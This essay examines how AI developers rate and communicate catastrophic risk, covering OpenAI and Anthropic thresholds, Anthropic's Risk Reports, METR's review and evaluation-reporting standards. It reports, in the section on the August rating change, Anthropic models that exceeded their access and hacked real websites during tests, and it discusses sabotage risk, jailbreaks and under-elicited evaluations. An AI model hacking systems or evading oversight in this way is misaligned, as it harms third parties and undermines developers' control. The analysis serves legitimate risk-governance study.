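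The "Critical" rating also rests on mixed evidence. In OpenAI's own trials, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a well-defended browser, without hints from the supervising experts. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems and gives no number. The company's conclusion is reasonable, especially since testers can easily underestimate a model, but another careful reviewer could have rated Astra High.

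Supporters can answer that every summary leaves things out and that the details are in the system card. The FDA, for instance, uses the same boxed warning for drugs with very different risks. This is a good defense of having levels, but some readers need more than the level. A regulator also has to know how strong the evidence is and how well the safeguards work.

### Who draws the line

Developers write their own thresholds and can change them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they played no part in its decisions. It also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that usage rules and wider social measures could deal with it better. One critic accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments",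 although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives the old version. A model met the old threshold if it could "significantly help" a team, such as one with expert backing and moderate resources, make and use a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. To meet the new one, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the rare experts such a team needs.

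A model like Mythos 5.1 could meet one version of the threshold but not the other. Anthropic's biologists gave it a median rating that meant it saved an expert meaningful time, which is arguably significant help but falls well short of replacing the expert. The new wording did not make the difference in every case, since Anthropic had already placed Mythos Preview below the threshold under the old wording.

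There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's change to its threshold. Almost any capable model helps experts to some extent, and the word "significantly" doesn't specify how much help is too much. It is easier to test whether a model can do a specialist's job. But the new threshold is also higher, and Anthropic adopted it as its models were getting more capable. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was correcting a badly written threshold or avoiding an inconvenient one. Anthropic could largely settle this question by rating its next few models under both versions. A drug company has less freedom to make such changes, because the FDA approves its label and the company must list major changes at the top.

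### Warnings before the line

Another weakness of thresholds for the worst outcomes is that partial evidence tends to lead developers to conclude that a model hasn't crossed them, even when everyone involved is honest. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could take a team all the way to a working novel weapon, so developers test single steps. They need evidence about nearly every step to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, while one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

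The thresholds for the individual steps are uncertain too. OpenAI used four tests of biological design to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical in biology, and the model scored below the threshold on all four. On one, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says three were difficult to set. It based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models are Critical in biology but is not confident that they aren't.

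Some developers set an alert threshold below the main one. Google DeepMind does this for each of its "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. In 2025, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

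Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk management framework, also from 2025, sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models with routine monitoring. Yellow models require stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and for red models developers must suspend development or release. When the laboratory applied the framework to recent models, it found none in the red zone. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most were yellow. The yellow zone gives developers a category for models whose risk is uncertain, but it doesn't distinguish those models from ones known to need stronger safeguards.

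A more detailed proposal would add several intermediate warning levels, each tied to one obstacle to building a weapon. The developer would announce in advance which results trigger which safeguards. These results might include how quickly novices finish a task in an uplift trial, or how often a human has to correct the model's work. Partial evidence would then count toward stronger safeguards, and a developer that didn't want to add them would have to explain why.

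Risk categories that trigger safeguards would make decisions between the main thresholds easier to check, but only if they are based on the right measurements. A warning level based on the virology benchmark would have stayed triggered since Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it would have provided no new information about later models. Uplift trials would give better triggers, but they are slow and expensive.

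## The case for a written judgement of overall risk

Some people doubt that even good triggers are enough to judge how dangerous a model is, because capability is only one part of the risk. They think the developer should weigh capabilities, safeguards and likely attackers together, then publish its conclusion and its reasons. The FDA likewise uses judgement rather than a formula to decide whether a side effect belongs under Warnings and Precautions.

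### Why Anthropic relies less on thresholds

Anthropic has moved toward this view in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because it thought they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Instead, it would make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold.

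In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It also no longer wants to promise a fixed level of safety regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

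The policy still contains thresholds. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as its current ones. But for the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic misuse will not become significantly more likely, and it leaves the developer to decide how. Anthropic admits that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

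Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new version broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. That is a loss, though perhaps smaller than it seems, since OpenAI had also firmly promised a halt but only slowed down when the time came. The new policy has not been stable either, as Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July.

In place of the old promises, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. It must describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate, so the company is still judging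 itself.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic published the first of these reports in February 2026. It covers four kinds of catastrophe, and most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. For each kind, Anthropic starts with a threat model, which describes how the harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Anthropic then describes its models' capabilities and its safeguards, and ends with an overall rating and its plans.

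| Risk | Main grounds for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards make sustained misuse difficult | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model lacks the necessary abilities | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by AI models, such as tampering with safety research | No sign of consistent dangerous goals, limited ability to deceive testers, and internal monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
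| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | The model is far from able to automate research fully | Very low |

The two capability levels alone would suggest the opposite order for Anthropic's weapons ratings and would omit the reasons for them. Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 might have crossed the threshold for known weapons and had not crossed the one for novel weapons, yet it rated the risk from known weapons lower. It had built its filters to stop people from making known weapons. It had not extended them to everything that might help with novel ones, because that could obstruct valuable biology research, and it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the loss to society. Novel weapons could also do far more damage.

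### Marginal and absolute risk across developers

Anthropic promises to assess each risk in both marginal and absolute terms. Marginal risk is the risk its own systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In medicine, absolute risk means how often a harm occurs, so people used to drug labels may expect a number, but Anthropic doesn't give one.

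The two measures can differ widely. Suppose other developers' models have already raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.2% to 1%, and an attacker needs only one helpful model. If another developer releases an equally capable and equally unprotected model, the chance stays at 1%, so the marginal risk is zero. But every developer could excuse its own release with this reasoning, and together they would have raised the chance of an attack fivefold. The absolute measure reveals this problem because it estimates the risk if every developer acted the same way. OpenAI relies on marginal reasoning when it reserves the right to relax its safeguards after a rival releases an unprotected model.

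Anthropic's policy sets extra requirements if the company considers the absolute risk high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

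None of this applied in February, when Anthropic gave the same rating on both measures for automated research and for both kinds of weapons, in identical wording and without a separate argument for either. Even together, the two measures don't show how dangerous AI is now. A careful developer in a careless industry could honestly report a low marginal risk and a low absolute risk while the chance of an attack was high.

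### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

The section on known weapons concerns individuals and small groups with modest resources. Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It thinks chemical weapons would reach a catastrophic scale only through many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to step in.

Anthropic argued that attackers could not get enough help from Opus 4.6. It did not claim that the model itself is harmless, because the model did well on tests and the company could not tell how much it would help a real attacker over a project lasting months. Anthropic did not know how skilled attackers would be, and experts disagreed about how much practical laboratory skill matters. It needed this argument only for its stronger models, since it argued that the weaker ones would add little to the risk even if an attacker had full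 access to them.

The case depends on how long an attacker would need the model's help. Making a biological weapon takes months, and Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or longer. The attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak that keeps working and doesn't make the model much less useful. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that a publicly known jailbreak of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it had not learned of any such public jailbreak since it introduced stronger filters in May 2025. Paid hackers and outside testers had found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped.

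Anthropic then considered seven other routes, one of which it redacted. An attacker might, for example, discover a jailbreak alone, buy one, abuse the account of a vetted customer who works without the filters, or steal the model. Anthropic judged most of these unlikely. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and in August corrected that rating to "low".

Because Anthropic published its reasoning, others can look for the weak points. The most important is the assumption about time. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, and that it has no confident view on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve. Another weak point is that the evidence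 on jailbreaks rests partly on a search of private forums that found none. Anthropic can't tell whether none existed or its contractors looked in the wrong places.

Several unlikely routes can also add up to a substantial risk. If each of seven independent routes had a 1% chance of working, at least one would work about 7% of the time. Anthropic doesn't give a probability for each route or combine the routes into a total, so a reader can follow each step and still not know how Anthropic concluded that the risk is "very low".

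A written report can also reveal changes that a category would not show. In 2025, Anthropic listed monitoring conversations after they end among the safeguards for its third safety level. In February 2026, it disclosed that it had given this monitoring a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. The safety level stayed the same, so a customer who knew only the level would have had no reason to suspect that a safeguard had weakened.

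### What the rating words mean

Anthropic's February report gives no numbers for "low", "very low" or "not negligible" in its summary or its sections on weapons and automated research. Mowshowitz knew of no strict definition in August either, and called the conclusion "kind of vibey". The FDA objects to "rare" on drug labels for much the same reason. Readers assign very different numbers to such words when none are given.

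The choice of number matters because the possible harm is so large. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A 1% yearly chance of another loss that size is an expected cost of $160 billion a year, and a 0.01% chance is $1.6 billion. Many people would call both chances very low, but the first would justify far more spending on safeguards.

Undefined words also make it hard to follow a risk over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February, Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Opus 4.6. The risk may have stayed the same, or it may have grown several times over within the range the phrase covers.

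Anthropic's August report was more quantitative, at least about novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful group's weapon would then be used, on purpose or by accident. For ten such groups, multiplying these figures gives a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest totals Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks even 1 in 50 is too low, but the breakdown lets him say which of the three figures he disputes, which he could not do if the report had only called the risk "low".

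The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. Anyone who chooses between "low" and "very low" must already have some rough idea of the size of the risk, and a published range would let readers see it, even though a developer might fear that the figures would look more precise than they are or that journalists would quote only the worst one.

### One word for the size of a risk and for confidence

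In August 2026, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers the danger that its own models might cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had called this risk "sabotage" in February and now called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one set of tests, its models had unintended access to the internet about 141,000 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old tests after similar trouble at OpenAI. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

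Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating even if the best guess stays the same. If there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 100 times the best guess, the average risk is about 11 times the best guess. Anthropic's decision was therefore reasonable. But a reader who sees only the new rating can't tell whether Anthropic found its models more dangerous than it had thought or trusted its own estimate less. A regulator might demand stronger safeguards in the first case, and better tests and monitoring in the second.

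The press coverage shows how easy the difference is to miss. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presented the danger as growing in its headline. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) correctly reported the change in wording and its cause, but described the category as one of "smaller hazards", although Anthropic had listed it among four catastrophic risks in February. Neither mistake is surprising, given that the report is 186 pages long.

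Mowshowitz would have rated the risk higher, as "medium". He also noticed that Anthropic rated one part of it, the chance that somebody deliberately trains a model to misbehave, as "low". A numerical scale would have made it obvious that the whole risk couldn't be "very low" if one part of it was "low".

Anthropic had already used better wording in February, when it described the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". That phrasing separates the size of the risk from Anthropic's confidence in its rating. If Anthropic had written in August that the risk was still very low but that it was now less sure, the headline might have been different.

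### METR's review

The argument in a Risk Report is most useful if someone outside the company checks it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked the February report's section on automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

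Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. The company's automated tests no longer settled the question. On one of them, the model scored 0.613, just above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set for ruling out this ability. Under a strict threshold, that score would have counted against the model, but Anthropic gave more weight to a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It reported that none thought the model could be turned into such a replacement within three months.

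METR found that the survey could not support such a strong claim. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model needed stricter treatment, which may have nudged them toward reassuring answers. Five of the 16 chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the others, and reported that they had misunderstood the question or become more doubtful about the model. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it had only summaries of the conversations.

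One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". METR also found a gap in the argument, because even if AI can't replace researchers completely, it could speed up research dangerously by doing all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR accepted the rating because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a risky field of science. Given only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. A reader who saw only the words "very low" would have been right about the risk but would have trusted Anthropic's case for it too much.

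METR wrote an updated version that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer and make one smaller change to its wording. METR dropped its objections on those two points but kept its main finding, that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate reply.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. METR hoped that future agreements would let the company redact sensitive details but not block publication. Anthropic still had a veto in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

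METR did not review the February sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said that it lacked the expertise to judge automation in those fields. Its criticism of the staff survey and its agreement on automated research are therefore not evidence for or against the weapons ratings. As it stood in February, Anthropic's policy required a full outside review only when a report covered models that could dramatically speed up research and the public version left out important information. For other reports, the company could choose whether to ask for one.

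## The case for standard evidence reports and short public labels

METR could accept Anthropic's February rating only because it had evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Most readers can't gather their own evidence, so they have to trust the developer's verdict, whether it is a risk category or a written judgement. Supporters of standard evidence reports want developers to publish their evidence in a fixed format, so that specialists could check it and compare it across models. Everyone else would get a short standard summary. Drug labels are organized in much the same way, with half a page of Highlights that point to numbered sections of evidence and advice.

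### What specialists need to check a result

A detailed format already exists for reporting how models do on chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who work at organizations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

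| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Who might misuse the ability and how, which scores would show that the model has or lacks it, and a sample question (redacted if necessary) |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
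| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out the model's full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | How human experts did, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how the model might improve in the coming months, how long staff had to weigh the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

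A grader gives each criterion 0.5 points if the report meets a minimum requirement, 1 point if it meets a stricter one, and 0 otherwise. On uncertainty, a report gets 0.5 for giving a confidence interval and 1 for also stating how many times the developer ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion that applies. Some criteria are alternatives, so a report on a multiple-choice test with a human comparison has to meet 20 of the 28. Information published elsewhere doesn't count, because a reader should find all the evidence in one document.

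Small scoring details can change a result a lot. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong, 75% if the tester leaves them out, and 80% if they count as correct. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its benchmark scores, while OpenAI counted them as correct on one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Under the standard, developers would have to explain any unusual scoring and report how much refusals affected the test.

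Developers sometimes change the test itself. To test its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published benchmark on laboratory protocols with open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless the developer documents what it changed.

The standard also has to avoid helping people who want to misuse a model. A developer may therefore leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body makes a statement about them. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires the public to trust the independent body about details that the public cannot check.

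### Good documentation of a bad test

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test. They grade only the reporting and warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe. For example, a developer could get full marks for its report on the virology benchmark, even though models have beaten the human experts on it since Claude Sonnet 3.7.

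In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn of "safetywashing", in which developers may present complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. Their system collects published results for thousands of models without requiring developers to fill in forms. It shows whether anyone could rerun a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Readers see a plain-language summary by default, and researchers can switch to a view that lists the missing settings. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately give no letter grades or pass marks, but admit they can't fully prevent people from mistaking completeness for quality.

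Their data suggest that poor documentation is still the more common problem, though most of the data concern ordinary benchmarks rather than dangerous capabilities. Of the results they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where developers and outside evaluators had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers had reported none of these settings and the outside evaluators had reported about one in six.

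Independent confirmation is rare too. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's reported scores on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these differences may come from comparing different tests, because the software that matches benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a sample. Still, a reader who finds a single score usually can't tell whether another tester would get the same one.

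SecureBio's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a second source can add. SecureBio tested versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, so it could separate what the model can do from what the safeguards let through. It used question benchmarks, longer tasks the model carried out as an agent, a test of whether the model refuses dangerous questions and answers harmless ones, and assessments by its own virologists. The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology benchmark, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It also scored slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability, though a reader with only the virology score might have inferred steady progress.

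SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. It still depended on OpenAI for access and had little time. It received the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It published its summary on 2 December, so the summary could not help anyone who adopted the model in the first two weeks.

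### Evidence that doesn't fit a table

The 2025 standard covers only benchmarks, so the assessments by SecureBio's virologists would be hard to report under it. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their criteria to suit expert probing and uplift trials too, but they expect those methods to need further criteria. This is a serious gap, because uplift trials come closer than benchmarks to measuring how much a model would help an attacker. If a developer reports its benchmarks in a thorough table and its expert panel in two loose paragraphs, readers may give more weight to the benchmarks, even though they are the weaker evidence.

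Supporters can point to CONSORT, medicine's long-standing checklist for reporting clinical trials. McCaslin and colleagues recommend it as a guide for reporting uplift trials until AI has its own checklist. They also interviewed people who had run such trials about what else readers need to know. For example, a trial that lasts a few days may miss what novices could learn over months, and a harmless stand-in may be easier or harder than the real task.

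The standard leaves some room for judgement. A developer has to explain how much each source of evidence, not just benchmarks, contributed to its conclusion, and describe any serious disagreements. In a made-up example, three of eight members of a safety team object to the conclusion. The report gives each objector's reasons, then describes how an outside panel and the company's leadership responded.

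This answers the objection well for uplift trials, which produce numbers that developers can report in a standard way. It works less well for expert probing. When Anthropic's three chemists disagreed about how much its model helped, a standard form could have recorded each one's rating and background, but it could not have shown who was right.

### Short labels for everyone else

Most people will never read a report with 28 criteria, even a clear one. In 2024, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed that AI systems in health care carry labels like those on prescription drugs. The label would list approved and unapproved uses, "ingredients" such as the training data, completed studies and possible side effects. In MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like we do prescription drugs?*, Ghassemi explains that users need to know when and where the data came from,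 because a model trained in one place tends to do worse in another. For models that can do many tasks, she puts more weight on stating which uses the developer has tested.

Developers and the organizations that deploy the models would write the first version of the label. A reviewer, which in health care could be a government agency, would then check the claims before anyone used the system. Ghassemi also expects labels to change how developers work. A developer that knew it would have to disclose that it had trained a model only on conversations with men might collect better data, and one that had to print the size of its expert panel might recruit more than a handful of people. These effects are plausible but are still predictions. A list of approved uses mainly helps people who want to use a system properly, so a label about misuse would need different contents.

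*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a short label against a full report. The card describes one use of an AI system. The top shows the purpose of that use, its risk level under the EU's AI Act and a code to scan for the full report. The middle lists the benefits, the risks and the measures against them, and the data and models involved. The bottom gives contact details and certifications.

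The study had 235 participants in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails for or against an AI system, one using a card and the other using a report. One system identified supermarket customers by their faces at the checkout, and the other read license plates in the car park. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

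| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card improved the emails by at least a point in every group and saved time. Members of the public who had the card scored higher than developers who had the report, although the two groups had slightly different tasks. So a short summary can help specialists too.

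The study is weaker evidence that a card helps people judge a risk correctly. The scorers looked for risks, safeguards and a clear recommendation, and the card lists risks and safeguards side by side, so a writer could score well by copying from it. Participants were free to recommend or reject the system, and nobody checked whether their level of worry matched the evidence. Face recognition at a checkout is also much easier to picture than a small chance of a catastrophic attack. Trials of the drug facts box, a one-page table of a medicine's benefits and harms, come closer to testing whether people judge risks correctly.

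Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision. Bogucka and colleagues reply that cards should not replace full reports, especially when a company must prove it complies with the law.

### Choices behind a single score

An overall score is shorter still, but whoever calculates it has to decide what counts towards it. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a website that lets readers change some of these decisions. It rates 18 models on the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The ratings draw on 19 benchmarks and run from F− to A+.

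Readers can choose how much a model's general ability should count against it. The formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the model's safety score on the benchmarks, c its general capability, and w a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose model A has a safety score of 90 and a capability of 60, while model B has 75 and 30. If w is 0, only safety behavior counts, and A leads by 90 to 75. If w is 0.5, B leads by about 72 to 60. Neither setting is wrong. Someone who trusts a model's refusals to hold would choose a low weight, and someone who expects attackers to get past them would choose a higher one.

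Readers can also switch between average and worst-case scores. The researchers asked the models several versions of each question. The average uses the scores for all versions, while the worst case uses only the lowest score for each question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3.7 Flash tie on the average, at about 72, but Llama's worst-case score is 36 and Qwen's is 49. The worst case is more relevant to misuse because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

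Some choices stay fixed, including which benchmarks count toward a grade. In the worst-case view, Anthropic's models get an A− for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, based on the average of two benchmarks that test how models respond to harmful requests. On a third benchmark, which tests for hazardous knowledge, they get an F, and all the other developers' models get an F or F−. Emmerson and colleagues show the third result but leave it out of the grade. The A− therefore means that the models seldom help with harmful requests, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they lack the knowledge to help.

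A small survey suggests that readers miss such limits. Of 21 volunteers who explored the site and rated their own understanding, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Only 12 thought the site made clear that one overall score is not enough to call a company safe. The researchers did not test the volunteers' actual understanding, which may have been worse than these ratings suggest.

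Developers' own labels have the same weakness. Samadi (2026) notes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium because of a single category, persuasion, and warns that readers may remember such a label but forget how the company arrived at it. OpenAI has since stopped tracking persuasion and dropped the "medium" level, so the rating now means little without the original explanation.

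Supporters reply that a short label is only the first layer, and that anyone who wants the details can follow a link. The survey partly supports them, since 15 of the 21 volunteers said they could easily find the sources and limitations behind a score. But fewer understood what the score left out, so the most important limitation should appear on the label itself, like the fixed sentence at the top of a drug label's Highlights. For the A− above, the label could state that the grade measures how models respond to dangerous requests, not what they know.

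### Gaming the comparison

Once the public can compare models by their test scores, developers have a reason to tune their models to the tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tried several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their model with rivals' outdated scores. Those benchmarks measured general ability, where a high score is good publicity. A low score looks better on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer benefits from not trying hard to find out everything its model can do.

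The reporting standard makes this harder to hide. A developer must describe its elicitation methods in detail and, for full credit, state whether it registered in advance which results would change its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues removed vague questions that a company could satisfy with an empty sentence. For example, they ask about the question writers' expertise instead of whether the report describes how the developer made the test. A determined company could still give true answers about a half-hearted effort, but a specialist would be more likely to notice.

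Emmerson and colleagues try to prevent gaming by changing the questions. Models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so the site scores them on reworded questions and simulated work situations instead of the originals. But rewriting can change what a question measures. A reviewer compared 96 rewrites with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation rewrites did.

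SecureBio has also revised its virology benchmark to make it harder for models to answer by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably don't explain its high score.

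## Whether readers understand graded risk statements

A short label can still mislead readers who understand its words differently from the people who wrote it. OpenAI sums up a model's abilities in a word such as "High", and Anthropic sums up a risk in a phrase such as "very low but not negligible". Psychologists have tested similar wording on readers for more than twenty years, mostly in descriptions of side effects and climate forecasts. Readers judge the size of a risk poorly from words alone and better from numbers, though many still get the numbers wrong.

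### The European frequency words

European regulators define each word for how often a side effect occurs with a number, so researchers can check readers' guesses against the official meaning. Berry, Knapp and Raynor reported four such studies with more than 750 people in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002). People who read one of these words overestimated the risk so much that the researchers advised against using the words in leaflets until someone had tested them on patients taking the drugs.

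*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies, describes a trial that compared words with numbers for describing side-effect risks to 120 people taking statins. Some read that constipation was a "common" side effect, and others that it affected 2.5% of patients. On average, those who read the word estimated the risk at 34.2%, and those who read the number estimated it at 8.1%. For pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation, the average estimate was 18% among people who read "rare" and 2.1% among people who read 0.04%. Each group had only about 30 people, so a few extreme guesses could have shifted these averages a lot. Even so, people who read the correct figure for pancreatitis overestimated the risk about fifty-fold on average.

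*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), which combined ten randomized trials, found the same pattern in larger samples. People told that a side effect was "very common" estimated its probability about 32 percentage points higher, on average, than people given a number. The difference was about 35 points for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". Officially, a rare side effect affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, so an error of ten points is 100 times the upper limit for "rare". People given numbers were also more willing to take the medicine, but at most half of them gave the correct probability afterwards. However, two British research groups ran all ten trials, and most participants were imagining an illness they did not have.

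Choosing better words probably won't solve the problem. In one study that Büchter and colleagues cite, patients took "almost never" to mean about 10%. In *People's understanding of verbal risk descriptors in patient information leaflets*, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) asked 1,003 adults in England how many people out of 10,000 would get a side effect described in various ways. The answers fell into two clusters, one for words such as "common", "likely" and "high chance", and one for words such as "uncommon", "unlikely" and "low chance". Within each cluster, adding "very" or "fairly" made almost no difference. Participants came closer to the official meanings when the side effect was severe, so readers might also exaggerate the risk less when the harm is a catastrophic attack.

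Readers also make mistakes when they convert numbers into words. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, researchers asked people to pick the European term that matched a given frequency. For 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the official answer, "uncommon". For 1 in 4,000, 34% chose "uncommon" and only 24% chose the official answer, "rare". Without agreed definitions, two employees of an AI company could assess a risk the same way but disagree about whether to call it "low" or "very low".

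### Likelihood words in climate reports

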